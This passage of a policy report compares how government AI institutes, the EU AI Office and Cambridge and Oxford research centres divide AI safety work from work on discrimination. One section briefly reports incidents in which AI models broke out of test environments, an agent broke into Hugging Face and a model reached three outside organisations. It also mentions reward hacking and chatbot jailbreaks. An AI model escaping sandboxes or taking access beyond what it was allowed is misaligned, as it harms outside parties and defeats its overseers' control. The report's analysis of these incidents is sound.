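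In June 2025, the Commerce Department turned the institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Its priorities became demonstrable risks, such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons, and the assessment of foreign AI systems. When CAISI evaluated models from the Chinese company DeepSeek that September, it also measured how often they repeated misleading claims favoured by the Chinese Communist Party. American officials therefore still consider some bias in AI a proper subject for government tests, though not the same kind as before.

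The two countries' institutes still cooperate on security, and in July 2026 they published a joint assessment of the cyber capabilities of Kimi K3, a Chinese model. But Britain kept a substantial programme of experiments with human participants, and CAISI's published priorities include nothing similar.

### Japan and Canada

Japan gave its institute a broader definition of safety. The institute's September 2024 guide to evaluating AI safety lists ten things to examine, including fairness and inclusion, privacy, and preventing misinformation and manipulation, alongside security and robustness. An evaluator who followed the guide would have to do some of Joseph's work as well as Ana's. But the guide is advice to organisations that build or provide AI systems, so it is little evidence of what the institute's own staff research.

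Canada is a more practical example. In 2025, its AI Safety Institute's research programme announced funding for a project on reducing dialect bias in AI, which is almost exactly Joseph's subject. Both countries' institutes also work on advanced AI, so a national safety institute can study discrimination too.

### Staff or ministers?

Ministers' decisions are the best explanation for why discrimination is missing. Kyle explicitly excluded bias, and the American agreement changed after a new administration took over. Ministers also added subjects. Kyle announced the criminal misuse team in February 2025, and in 2026 the institute listed crime first among the risks for Societal Impacts.

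Among the social subjects that ministers allowed, staffing better explains which ones prospered. The institute announced its interest in psychological effects just as Summerfield arrived, a year before Kyle's intervention. Summerfield, Hannah Rose Kirk and Ed Saunders co-wrote both the 2026 persuasion study and the reliance study, so a small group accounts for much of this work.

It is harder to say whether sitting near safety researchers changed what this group studied. *Research Assistant*, a June 2026 job advertisement for the AI Security Institute's Human Influence team, describes projects that combine AI safety with social, cognitive and behavioural science. The team is mixed in a sense, but the people on its social-science side mostly study behaviour, not fairness. Kirk also had wide interests before she joined the institute, and had co-written a 2021 paper on how language models associate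 jobs with gender, ethnicity and other characteristics. Since joining, she has published on persuasion and attachment. Her colleagues may have influenced that change of subject, but so may the institute's announced decision not to focus on bias.

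## How does the EU AI Office handle systemic risk and fundamental rights together?

The EU AI Office regulates the risks from the most capable AI models and enforces some of Europe's protections for fundamental rights, which are the rights in the EU Charter, such as privacy, non-discrimination and free expression. These jobs overlap because harm to fundamental rights can legally count as a systemic risk, but they have different timetables. The Office has had full powers over model developers since August 2026, while the main rules on AI in hiring, education and the courts will not apply until December 2027. The Office is recruiting specialists and funding research in both areas, but there is no public example yet of its safety and compliance staff working on a case together.

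### The Office and its units

The European Commission created the Office in January 2024 inside DG CONNECT, its department for digital policy (European Commission, 2024). The Office is not an independent agency, and its decisions are legally the Commission's. A change of political priorities could therefore affect its work, as ministers' decisions affected the work of the British institute.

The European Commission's *European AI Office* page lists six units. The legal unit, Regulation and Compliance, advertised in July 2026 for a lawyer to monitor companies, investigate possible infringements, deal with national governments, and help write guidelines and codes, according to the Commission's *Make a difference* (2026). The AI Safety unit looks at how risks such as cyberattacks and loss of control are managed in the most advanced models, according to Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act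 Rules as Commission Expands Staffing* (2026).

None of the AI Office's six units is an ethics unit. Even AI for Societal Good works on things like weather modelling and cancer diagnosis, according to EUbusiness. Two more units fund research and encourage companies to use AI, and the sixth covers health and life science. Ana would apply to AI Safety, and Joseph would probably end up advising lawyers in Regulation and Compliance.

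AI Safety seems to be larger than Regulation and Compliance. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, told a member of the European Parliament in 2026 that the Office had more than 140 staff. Pisonero Hernández reports in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office* that over 40 of them worked in AI Safety, most with technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity. Politis gives a combined figure of 71 for the two units, which leaves about 30 people for Regulation and Compliance, although it covers much more of the law.

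The Office also has two advisers, one for science and one for international affairs, but no equivalent post for fundamental rights. The Commission chose Alessandro Abate, an Oxford computer scientist known for work on the safety, verification and control of AI systems, as lead scientific adviser.

### Rules for models and rules for uses

The AI Act regulates general-purpose models, such as the ones behind chatbots, separately from uses of AI. Every provider of such a model must document it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. If the model poses systemic risk, the provider must also test it, assess and reduce that risk, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations.

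The European Commission's *Article 3* gives a three-part legal definition of systemic risk. The risk must be "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models, meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. It must have a significant impact on the EU market, because of either the models' reach or actual or foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. And it must be able to spread at scale through the products that companies build on the model.

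Discrimination can easily meet the second and third conditions. It is much less clear whether it meets the first, and most of the argument over the Code of Practice was about that question.

The AI Act's rules on how AI is used start from people's rights. The Act bans some practices outright, such as unfair scoring that threatens people's rights, and allows others, classed as "high-risk", under conditions. The *AI Act Compliance Checker Flowchart* (artificialintelligenceact.eu, 2025) lists the high-risk areas, including employment, education, policing, migration, the courts and access to essential services. The provider of a high-risk system has to manage its risks, check the training data for bias and make human oversight possible. *Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. and Council* also requires public authorities to assess such a system's impact on fundamental rights before they use it.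 The same requirement applies to companies that use one to judge creditworthiness or price insurance.

Only the Commission, through the AI Office, supervises providers of general-purpose models. The Office also supervises applications made by the same company as the underlying model, and those built into very large online platforms or search engines. National authorities supervise most of the rest (Mondaq, *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*, 2026). So national offices in 27 countries do a lot of the fundamental-rights work, without anyone from AI Safety on staff.

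### The dispute over the Code of Practice

The Act does not specify exactly how a provider should assess systemic risk. Independent experts therefore wrote a Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, with comments from companies, researchers and civil-society groups. Signing is voluntary, but a provider that doesn't sign has to show in some other way that it complies with the Act.

The experts gave discrimination less prominence as drafting went on. The first draft, in November 2024, had alignment with the Charter as a guiding principle, according to DigiCon's *European Artificial Intelligence Office published first Draft*, and included large-scale discrimination among its six systemic risks. In the second draft, the experts divided the list into "systemic risks", such as nuclear risks and loss of oversight, and "additional risks for consideration", which included fundamental rights. In the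 third, in March 2025, they put discrimination and privacy on a list of risks that providers could choose to consider.

CDT, a digital rights organisation, objected that the Act's preamble gives harmful bias and discrimination as examples of the risks these models pose. CDT's *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025) attributed the change to a narrow reading of the law, under which a risk is systemic only if a model's high-impact capabilities cause it.

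Civil-society groups that had taken part in the drafting also wrote a joint letter about the practical consequences. In the version that CDT published, they argued that external assessors would check only the risks that the provider had picked. The 5Rights Foundation's *Joint letter on behalf of Civil Society participants* (2025) adds that a provider could refuse to tell companies building on its model about any risk it had not selected. The groups also feared that a code that treated rights as optional would be a poor basis for later technical standards. CAIDP, another participant, complained that the draft had downgraded rights to "optional", and WITNESS (2025), a human rights organisation, thought it weakened safeguards for no clear purpose.

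The critics sometimes overstated their case. Tech Policy Press' *Human Rights Are Universal, Not Optional* quotes the drafters' note that "systemic risk tiers" were now compulsory only for selected risks. Tiers are levels of severity that a provider defines in advance, so the note concerns how providers measure a risk, not whether they must consider it. The article has much better evidence for the critics' case in its list of optional risks, which includes non-discrimination, privacy and free expression. It also reports that an unnamed participant in a private meeting wanted lighter requirements so that Europe would not miss out on AI. This view may have influenced the drafters, but one anonymous remark isn't enough to establish that.

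With the third draft, the chairs published two FAQs and an explainer and asked for written comments by 30 March, according to the European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025). Their most important reply was the final text in July, a compromise. A provider that signs the Code must always assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons or accidents; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. It must also look for other systemic risks, including risks to fundamental rights such as non-discrimination, but it makes the initial decision about whether a risk it finds is systemic.

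Some critics were fairly satisfied. In *The EU GPAI Code of Practice*, WITNESS welcomed a clearer and more comprehensive approach to systemic risk but still wanted sociotechnical evaluation to be an integral part of the assessment. According to the IAPP's *European Commission receives final version of general-purpose AI code of practice*, Brando Benifei, one of the Parliament's negotiators on the Act, said that he and his colleagues had secured important provisions on fundamental rights, but that companies had also obtained important concessions.

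The wording of the law partly supports the narrow reading. The definition requires a risk to be specific to high-impact capabilities, and much simpler software has discriminated for years. But the drafters could have respected that condition without making the risk optional, by requiring every provider to test for large-scale discrimination and then decide whether the condition was met. The final Code is closer to this approach.

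### A model that discriminates in hiring

Suppose Calder sells its model to 50 companies whose recruitment software uses it to rank CVs. Joseph finds that the model recommends 30% of applicants with typical local names for interview, but only 24% of equally qualified applicants with Arabic names. If 200,000 people with Arabic names apply through this software in a year, the gap means 12,000 fewer of them are recommended for interview. An individual employer might not notice, because each sees only a few hundred applications.

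Under the rules for models, Calder has to ask whether this is a systemic risk. Ana and Joseph could run the same CVs through an older, much weaker model. If they found the same six-point gap, Calder could argue that the problem has nothing to do with high-impact capabilities and leave it out of the full assessment. But if the older model treated everyone alike, and the new one discriminated because it was good enough to guess applicants' backgrounds from their schools and hobbies, the risk would be specific to an advanced capability. Calder would then have to analyse it, reduce it and report on it to the AI Office.

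The first outcome is hard to defend to the applicants, who lose the same 12,000 interviews either way. A broader argument is that the risk is systemic in both cases, because 50 companies chose Calder's model for its capabilities and so spread its bias much further than the old model's. The AI Office could take that view, but it hasn't published a decision on it.

The rules for uses apply to the recruitment software instead of the model. Software that ranks applicants is high-risk because it falls under employment. Systems that pose no significant risk to people's rights, for example because they do only a narrow clerical task, are exempt unless they profile people, as this one almost certainly does. The software company would have to look for bias and reduce it, whether or not an advanced capability caused it. A private employer would not have to assess the software's impact on fundamental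 rights before using it, because hiring by private companies is not among the uses that require an assessment.

| | Rules for the model | Rules for the hiring software |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Who must act | Calder | The software company and, to a lesser extent, the employer |
| What they must find out | Whether discrimination is a systemic risk of the model | Whether the software is biased, and how to reduce the bias |
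| Who enforces | AI Office | A national authority, or the AI Office if Calder makes the software too |
| Enforceable from | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |

The civil-society groups' worry about information applies here, because a small software company may be unable to work out why the model prefers some names. If Calder decides that the risk isn't systemic and keeps Joseph's results to itself, 50 companies have to discover the same bias separately. The 2026 amendments allow Calder to use sensitive personal data, such as ethnic origin, where this is strictly necessary to detect bias. But according to the text in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents*, this permission creates no duty to look for bias.

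A rejected applicant would struggle to raise the matter with the AI Office. Its public complaint form covers AI systems under its supervision but not the duties of model providers, according to Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026). The software companies have their own channel for complaints about a model. Joseph could use a third channel, which lets people who work with model providers report anonymously, including about dangers to fundamental rights. On paper, this channel is broader than Anthropic's anonymous one.

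### What the Office has enforced since August 2026

On 2 August 2026, the Office gained the power to demand information from model providers, access their models, order corrective measures and impose fines. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of a provider's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026).

The first formal requests for information followed within the month. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers, dates them to 24 August in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, while Mondaq gives 29 August. One set covered safety and security, including outside testing of models and monitoring of their use. Another went to more than 30 companies that had not published proper summaries of their training data, and also covered their compliance with copyright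 law. According to Mätzler, providers of models with systemic risk also received questions about their additional duties.

Recent accidents seem to have shaped the security requests. etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026), citing the German technology site Heise, reports that the requests followed incidents in which models broke out of test environments. It also reports that the Commission is building its own secure environments to test advanced models. In October, Virkkunen said the Office had asked about "security, external evaluation and monitoring how models are used", according to a Euronews report relayed by Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026). The requests went to companies including OpenAI, whose agent had broken into the AI platform Hugging Face, and Anthropic, whose model had gained access to three outside organisations. Legal experts disagree about whether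 the Act applies. One likely reason is that it excludes models that companies use only for research or development before putting them on the market.

The known requests cover Ana's subjects and copyright, but none of these accounts mentions discrimination, which is Joseph's subject. The Office may have asked about it in the extra questions on systemic risk, which are not public. It is also sensible to start with models that have just attacked other people's computers.

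### Do the dates put the two mandates on an unequal footing?

The rules for high-risk uses such as hiring were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026, the day the Office gained its powers over model providers. Six days earlier, a set of amendments called the Digital Omnibus came into force. It delayed the hiring rules to 2 December 2027 and the rules for AI inside regulated products, such as medical devices, to 2 August 2028. The Commission argued mainly that the technical standards companies needed were not ready. This is not a judgement that discrimination matters less, but the effect is much the same for the 16 months that the hiring rules are delayed.

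People are still protected during the delay. An employer that rejects someone because of ethnic origin still breaks equality law, and the applicant can sue. The Act's bans on the most harmful practices have applied since February 2025. The maximum fine for breaking them, €35 million or 7% of turnover, is higher than the fine a model provider faces for ignoring the risk of loss of control. In August 2026, companies also had to start telling people when they are talking to a chatbot. New bans on AI systems that produce sexual images of people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material, took effect on 2 December.

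For discrimination in hiring, though, the two are plainly not treated equally. Until December 2027, the duty to assess systemic risk is the only part of the Act likely to make Calder look into Joseph's finding, and Calder may be able to avoid it by showing that an older model is just as biased. Postponing the hiring rules has therefore made the Code's compromise more important than it looked in July 2025, when those rules were only a year away.

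The Commission could fix part of this without changing the law. Its *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) lists threats to fundamental rights as a large-scale harm that providers must address, alongside the Code's four compulsory risks. If the Commission means this, the Office can already ask providers how they tested for discrimination and why they did or didn't consider it a systemic risk.

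Contact between groups is supposed to work best when, among other conditions, they have equal status. Different timetables do not necessarily make the staff unequal, but a safety specialist at the Office can now work on cases against the world's largest AI companies, while a specialist in hiring discrimination mostly prepares for rules that do not yet apply.

### Do the units work together?

The AI Office's AI Safety unit and its Regulation and Compliance unit are in the same directorate, so they share a reporting line. The best sign that they intend to work together more closely is a joint call for about 40 new staff in 2027, the European Commission's *Job opportunities within the AI Office* (2026). It announces "multidisciplinary case teams" to investigate possible breaches of the AI Act. A single job profile covers both safety specialists with experience in alignment or red-teaming and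 sociotechnical specialists who can run experiments and surveys on AI's effects on society. Either kind of specialist could join either unit, so the AI Safety unit may soon employ social scientists.

If Ana and Joseph joined the same case team, they would be a mixed team in the full sense. But the call describes future posts, which depend on the 2027 budget and start with one-year contracts. It shows what the Office wants, but not how its 71 current staff spend their time.

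The Office's research contracts are better evidence, because the work has started. In May 2025, the Commission invited bids for €9 million of technical help, according to MLex's *Contract for systemic risks under AI Act issued by EU Commission* (2025). The tender notice, the European Commission's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), has one lot for each of the Code's four compulsory risks, a fifth for "sociotechnical risks", and a sixth for shared software to test how models behave as agents. The Office was therefore prepared to treat social harms as part of AI safety, even though the Code doesn't always require companies to assess them.

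The first five lots also have similar tasks. Contractors hold workshops with the Office to work out how a harm could happen, set thresholds for concern, build private tests and brief the Office on new developments. This applies a safety researcher's method to an ethics researcher's subject. In Calder's case, a contractor might trace how a biased ranking passes from the model through the software to an employer, decide how large a gap is unacceptable, and write a test whose questions Calder has never seen, so that Calder cannot train its model to pass it.

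The contractors are mostly divided between AI safety and AI ethics. FAR.AI, an AI safety research organisation, leads the lot on chemical, biological and nuclear risks, and its partners include SaferAI, GovAI and SecureBio (SecureBio, 2026). Technopolis Group's *AI safety project work the European Commission's AI Office* (2026) describes a different group for the sociotechnical lot, including the Dutch research organisation TNO, Algorithm Audit, which examines algorithms for bias, and academics from Leiden and Oxford. That project runs until the end of 2028. *FAR.AI Selected to Lead EU AI Act CBRN Risk Consortium* reports that FAR.AI also does red-teaming for the manipulation lot, but there is no public evidence that the safety groups and the bias specialists test anything together. Unless the Office combines their results, this arrangement is close to compartmentalized coexistence.

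A hiring tool that Calder built itself would be the obvious case for a joint team, because the AI Office would enforce the rules for both the model and the tool. AI Safety could test whether an advanced capability caused the bias, while Regulation and Compliance judged whether Calder had done enough to prevent it. The units cannot bring a case over Calder's efforts to prevent bias until December 2027.

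## What have university centres that house both kinds of research produced?

The best-known joint output of university centres is a set of arguments about how safety and ethics researchers could cooperate. Their staff have also written policy proposals that serve both communities, but seem to have done fewer studies of actual AI systems than company researchers. Cambridge is the main example, because two of its centres have shared people and projects for about a decade.

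### Cambridge's two centres

The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) came first. The philosopher Huw Price, the astronomer Martin Rees and Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype and later an early investor in Anthropic, founded it in 2012 to study threats to human survival. AI is only one of its subjects. Around 2020, it also listed biological risks, the global environment and the management of extreme technological risks, so many of its researchers are not AI safety researchers.

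The Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence (CFI) grew out of CSER. In December 2015, the Leverhulme Trust, a British research charity, granted Cambridge £10 million over ten years for a proposal that Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, CSER's executive director, had helped develop. Ó hÉigeartaigh wrote in *$15 Million Granted by Leverhulme to New AI Research Center at Cambridge* (2015) that long-term AI safety would be central to CFI but that its remit would be broader than CSER's. He gave autonomous weapons as his example of a near-term problem and did not mention discrimination.

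CFI has since taken on a lot of ethics work. By 2023, it had researchers working on justice and discrimination and ran a master's course in AI ethics, according to the University of Cambridge's *Ensuring technology benefits humanity*. Stephen Cave, CFI's academic director, co-wrote a 2020 paper on why people so often imagine intelligent machines as white.

The centres had a few people in common. Price co-founded one and was the first director of the other. Ó hÉigeartaigh, who was involved in both, had earlier managed research programmes at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, according to BBVA OpenMind's *Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh*.

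The two centres' clearest joint project is a programme called AI: Futures and Responsibility. Its researchers study how AI could have extreme or long-lasting effects on society, look for measures that would help in many possible futures, and take their recommendations to governments and companies. The subject is closer to Ana's interests than to Joseph's, but the researchers also consult a wide range of people about these futures, a method ethics researchers often favour.

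CSER staff also helped write a large 2020 report on how AI developers could back up claims about their systems. Shahar Avin and Haydn Belfield of CSER were among the lead authors, along with researchers from OpenAI. They recommended that companies pay outsiders to find bias as well as safety flaws. At Calder, one such scheme could reward both a user who gets the chatbot to explain how to make a bomb and a user who shows that it misunderstands dialect.

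In November 2023, the university put CSER and CFI into a new Institute for Technology and Humanity, together with the Centre for Human-Inspired AI, which develops AI systems. The institute is part of the School of Arts and Humanities. It says its centres continue their own work and collaborate when opportunities arise, so Ana and Joseph would belong to the same institute but might not work on a project together.

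The staff list suggests that the centres have stayed fairly separate. In May 2026, the Institute for Technology and Humanity's *People* page listed 27 academic staff. Of the first 15 in alphabetical order, eight belonged to CFI, five to Human-Inspired AI and two to CSER, and none had a post in two centres. The institute's co-directors, Cave and Anna Korhonen, came from CFI and Human-Inspired AI. Dorian Peters, an associate director of CFI, said at the launch that her colleagues had none of academia's usual "tribalism", but she was talking about respect between disciplines. People are also unlikely to criticise colleagues in launch publicity.

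### Why each side might need the other

Seth Baum of the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute called the two sides "presentists" and "futurists" in *Reconciliation Between Factions Focused on Near-Term and Long-Term Artificial Intelligence* (2018). He thought that instead of arguing with each other, they should unite against people who develop AI out of intellectual curiosity without enough regard for its effects on society.

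Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2019), in *Bridging near- and long-term concerns about AI*, argued that each side has practical reasons to take the other's work seriously. People who worry about the distant future should care about policies, research directions and collaborations that begin now, because these could change what happens decades later. People who work on present harms could use the other side's forecasts and contingency plans.

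The EU's AI Act is an example of the first claim. The Commission's 2021 draft dealt mainly with particular uses of AI, such as hiring. Lawmakers later added rules for general-purpose models, which the AI Office now uses to ask companies about loss of control. A safety researcher who ignored the draft because it was about hiring would have missed the start of Europe's main law on her subject.

The second claim is harder to test, but forecasts would probably have helped researchers like Joseph. Someone who studied bias in search engines in 2019 had little reason to ask what happens when a teenager talks to the same chatbot every night. A colleague tracking the progress of language models might have raised the question early enough to prepare a study.

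However, these connections don't show how an employer should divide its budget, and someone might believe that much larger changes will make today's problems insignificant. Stix and Maas (2021) reply in *Bridging the Gap* that present harms affect how well a society can cope with later dangers. This is plausible for disinformation, which makes it harder to agree on any response, but less obvious for a faulty CV filter.

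Some ethics researchers reject the alliance altogether. In 2023, the linguist Emily Bender said that people who focus on existential risk were "not natural allies" of those who work on present harms. Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres went further and linked longtermism, the view that the far future should be a moral priority, to eugenics. If Joseph believed that, showing him that Ana's forecasts were useful would not help.

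In *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, a position paper from the campaign group AlgorithmWatch, Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025) say they take short-, mid- and long-term risks seriously. But they object to debates built on extreme positions about superintelligence, which they think undermine AI governance. Safety and ethics researchers could work together despite that disagreement, because it concerns how to describe a risk rather than whether to study it.

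### Four questions instead of one

The words "near-term" and "long-term" may cause part of the trouble. In *Beyond Near- and Long-Term* (2020), Carina Prunkl, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, and Jess Whittlestone, then at CFI, split the distinction into four dimensions, each a spectrum.

Suppose Ana studies reward hacking in Calder's chatbot, while Joseph studies whether the same chatbot, used as a school tutor, teaches children less well if they write in dialect.

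| Dimension | What it asks | Ana's project | Joseph's project |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Capabilities | How advanced are the AI systems? | Current, as practice for later ones | Current |
| Impacts | How far ahead are the effects? | Mostly years or decades | Immediate, but perhaps lasting for decades |
| Certainty | How well do we understand the problem? | The flaw is clear; a resulting disaster is speculative | The errors are measurable; their effect on careers is uncertain |
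| Extremity | How large could the harm be? | Possibly catastrophic | Serious for many children, but not catastrophic |

Ana and Joseph hardly differ on capabilities and partly overlap on impacts. They differ mainly over how extreme and how certain a harm must be before it deserves their time. Prunkl and Whittlestone suspect that the tension between extremity and certainty is a central cause of the divide, since the worst possible outcomes tend to be the hardest to predict.

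Prunkl and Whittlestone illustrate the confusion with a dispute from 2016. The computer scientist Oren Etzioni argued against Nick Bostrom's warnings by citing a survey in which experts did not expect superhuman AI soon. Allan Dafoe and Stuart Russell replied that Bostrom's argument did not depend on superhuman AI arriving soon. According to Prunkl and Whittlestone, the real disagreement was over whether work on the problem was important and feasible now, which a survey about dates could not settle.

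The four dimensions also show where research is missing. Prunkl and Whittlestone charted three organisations by the AI capabilities and impacts they studied. They placed New York's AI Now Institute firmly among current systems and immediate effects. They placed the Centre for the Governance of AI, then at Oxford, mostly among long-term effects of both current and advanced systems, and gave CFI a much wider range. These placements are their own judgement, and one of them worked at CFI. They placed their own research in a neglected area, the long-lasting effects of fairly ordinary systems.

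The University of Cambridge essay *Why the AI impacts ecosystem must move beyond ‘near-term’ and ‘long-term’* recommends looking 5 to 15 years ahead. A technology's effects are hard to predict while it is new and hard to change once everyone uses it, so the best time to act is somewhere in between. One of the essay's examples is language models that run fake online personas, and the British institute's experiments on persuasion suggest that this example is still relevant.

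One effective altruist objected that Prunkl and Whittlestone's examples, such as lasting inequality, were not really long-term. To a longtermist, "long-term" can mean centuries or millions of years, while Prunkl and Whittlestone may have meant decades. But this misunderstanding is a good argument for their first recommendation, to say exactly what "long-term" means each time.

The old labels have become less accurate since then. According to Stanford HAI, participants at the 2023 Stanford workshop noted that rapid progress had led people in AI safety to focus on dangers that could emerge within five to ten years. A fairness researcher who studies how schooling affects careers may now be looking further ahead than a safety researcher.

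### Agreement without shared reasons

Charlotte Stix, then at Eindhoven University of Technology, and Matthijs Maas, of CSER, proposed that the communities set aside their deeper disagreements. They borrowed the idea of an "incompletely theorized agreement" from constitutional law. In such an agreement, people support the same rule for different reasons without trying to settle whose reasons are right. Stix and Maas think it suits cases where the underlying dispute is unlikely to end soon and a practical problem is urgent. The most famous precedent they cite is the Universal Declaration of Human Rights.

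Stix and Maas support the case for unity with history. In the 1950s and 1960s, technical and social scientists who opposed missile defences agreed on concrete goals and helped prepare the 1972 treaty that limited these defences. Nanotechnology researchers, by contrast, had a public fight in 2003 that left a crude picture of their field. These cases are suggestive, but Stix and Maas chose only three, including a 1975 conference on genetic engineering, and many other things influenced the outcomes.

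They name four areas where agreement looks possible: norms for publishing research that others could misuse, military AI, the protection of public debate, and limits on technologies that shape what people see and believe. On the last of these, Joseph might object to companies that manipulate customers, and Ana might fear a government that uses AI to make its own values permanent. Both could support a law requiring such systems to be transparent.

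Suppose Ana and Joseph campaign together for a law that gives independent testers 30 days with every new model. Ana wants tests for deception and Joseph wants tests for discrimination. The law passes, but the regulator hires one team, which has time for only one set of tests. Ana and Joseph hadn't agreed on what to test first, so they resume their old argument.

Stix and Maas foresee this problem, warning that such agreements can break without notice because nobody has examined their limits. Agreeing early can also end a conversation that would have led both sides to a better policy. They think the worst result is agreement on a vague principle like "responsible development", which hides the dispute without producing a rule.

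Europe's Code of Practice is a partial test of incompletely theorized agreement, in which people support the same rule for different reasons. Such agreement works better for adding a rule than for ranking two problems. Both communities care about harmful manipulation, one of the Code's four compulsory risks, and nobody had to decide whether the reason was to protect present voters or future generations. Discrimination was much harder, because the drafters had to decide whether it counted as the same kind of risk.

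The quarrels of 2023 were another setback. That May, the Center for AI Safety published a statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI "should be a global priority". Signatories endorsed a reason but no policy, almost the reverse of what Stix and Maas had recommended. Many ethics researchers attacked the statement, but they had also attacked the Future of Life Institute's letter two months earlier, which contained a concrete proposal to pause training. A specific policy is evidently not enough if people distrust whoever proposes it.

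A small group of researchers wrote these papers. Stix and Maas thank Baum, Belfield, Prunkl and Whittlestone for comments on their draft, and Stix, Prunkl and Ó hÉigeartaigh all contributed to the 2020 report that recommended payments for finding bias. These researchers had more contact than co-authorship figures for any one paper would show, but most of them were already interested in both fields. The Cambridge centres gave them somewhere to meet, and there is little sign that anyone hostile changed their mind there.

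### Oxford, Montreal and Toronto

Oxford kept its two kinds of research apart. Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) in 2005, and its staff worked on existential risks and AI safety. The Institute for Ethics in AI opened in 2021 with money from a £150 million gift to the university by the financier Stephen Schwarzman, which also paid for a humanities building. Both institutes belonged to the Faculty of Philosophy but had separate directors, donors and programmes.

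FHI closed in April 2024. According to its closing statement, the faculty froze its fundraising and hiring in 2020 and decided in late 2023 not to renew the remaining contracts. This is FHI's own account, but it shows that a rich donor can't keep a centre open if the university won't let it hire.

Oxford is a poor control group for Cambridge. Its two institutes overlapped for only about three years, and one of them couldn't recruit during that time. CFI also had an Oxford branch under Bostrom, and Prunkl wrote her paper with a colleague in Cambridge while she was at FHI. She later moved to the Institute for Ethics in AI, so one person could work on both sides even in a divided faculty.

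Mila, an AI institute in Montreal, covers both fields more loosely. Its founder, Yoshua Bengio, is one of the most prominent scientists to warn about losing control of AI. Shalaleh Rismani, who was also at Mila, presented a method at Stanford that applies safety engineering to responsible AI. An analyst lists the losses to avoid, maps who controls what, and then looks for actions that could cause a loss. For hiring software, the loss might be that a qualified applicant is rejected, and the action that causes it might be that a recruiter reads only the top 20 CVs.

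Toronto's Schwartz Reisman Institute also has researchers in both fields, including David Duvenaud, who co-supervised Anthropic's study of disempowerment, and Karina Vold, a philosopher who previously worked at CFI. At both institutes, however, many senior researchers have their main posts in university departments, so they may meet at seminars without ever sharing a project or a manager.

### What happened at Stanford

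The Workshop on Sociotechnical AI Safety, on 16 and 17 November 2023, brought together academics and staff from companies including Google DeepMind, Anthropic and Hugging Face. Shazeda Ahmed, of UCLA, opened with a talk on how members of the AI safety community maintain it through online forums, forecasting, research and prize competitions, and on its close ties to effective altruism. In the discussion, she suggested that ethics researchers could learn from how the safety community builds itself.

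Dylan Hadfield-Menell, of MIT, derived his argument for bringing in more people from a standard result in AI safety. If an AI system's goal covers only some of the things its user cares about, and those things compete for resources, the system will keep taking resources from whatever the goal leaves out. He and Simon Zhuang proved that, under certain assumptions, the outcome can become arbitrarily bad for the user.

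The same mathematics applies if the things left out belong to other people. Suppose Calder spends 100 hours a month improving its chatbot, 25 for each of four groups of users. It then lets a program allocate the hours to maximise a score that covers only three of the groups. The program gives each of those three about 33 hours and the fourth none, which leaves the fourth group worse off than if Calder had never optimised anything.

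The audience questioned how well this describes real systems. If Calder's improvements for one group also help the others, the fourth group may gain even though it isn't counted in the score. The argument still gives Ana a reason, in her own terms, to ask Joseph who her measurements leave out.

Two company projects tried to give more people a say in how models are trained. Nahema Marchal and Iason Gabriel, of Google DeepMind, held focus groups with women, African Americans, Latinos and Southeast Asian Americans, and turned the discussions into rules for a chatbot. The rules differed in important ways from those developers had written. Deep Ganguli, of Anthropic, reported that about 1,000 Americans had proposed and voted on principles for a model. The model trained on these principles performed as well as one trained on the company's own and showed slightly less bias on a standard test.

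Participants widely agreed that training on human feedback has limits, and many thought it comes too late in a model's development. They disagreed more about who should decide what a model learns. Some doubted that a private company should run a democratic process. Others worried that keeping only the rules most people accept would favour the majority. Mark Riedl, of Georgia Tech, suggested that AI should follow a community's norms instead of abstract values, but the audience asked which part of the community would choose the norms.

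Earlier that year, Riedl had objected that the focus on extinction implied that other harms weren't happening or didn't matter. His presence is a small sign that critics of that focus were willing to talk to safety researchers.

Later research is difficult to trace to the meeting. The organisers were already planning a series of related events, according to the McCoy Family Center for Ethics in Society's *Toward a More Expansive Perspective on AI Safety*. Anthropic's project became a FAccT paper in 2024, but the company had announced its results a month before the workshop. Lazar hoped that President Biden's new executive order on AI might ease the conflict between factions, but President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

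### Money and posts

Funders influence which side of a joint centre grows. Prunkl and Whittlestone quote the grant-maker Open Philanthropy as preferring, all else equal, to work on developments that affect more people more deeply. A donor with that preference would probably fund Ana's project before Joseph's, while a charity for disadvantaged children would do the opposite. The Leverhulme Trust's broad ten-year grant let CFI pay for both kinds of work and gave it time to change direction.

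With less security, CSER has recently had a rapid turnover of directors. The historian Matthew Connelly became director in July 2023 (CSER, 2023) and was leaving for Columbia University by late 2024. The advertisement for his successor, *Director (Fixed term)*, offered an initial one-year post that could become permanent only if a new master's course in global risk succeeded. S. M. Amadae, a political scientist who studies nuclear war, climate change and AI's effect on the control of catastrophic risks, took over in March 2025.

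A director on a one-year contract who also has to raise funds and support a new course is poorly placed to start a five-year project with another centre. Teaching can help, because one course can cover both fields and student fees don't depend on a donor's view of extinction risk. But it favours subjects that attract students.

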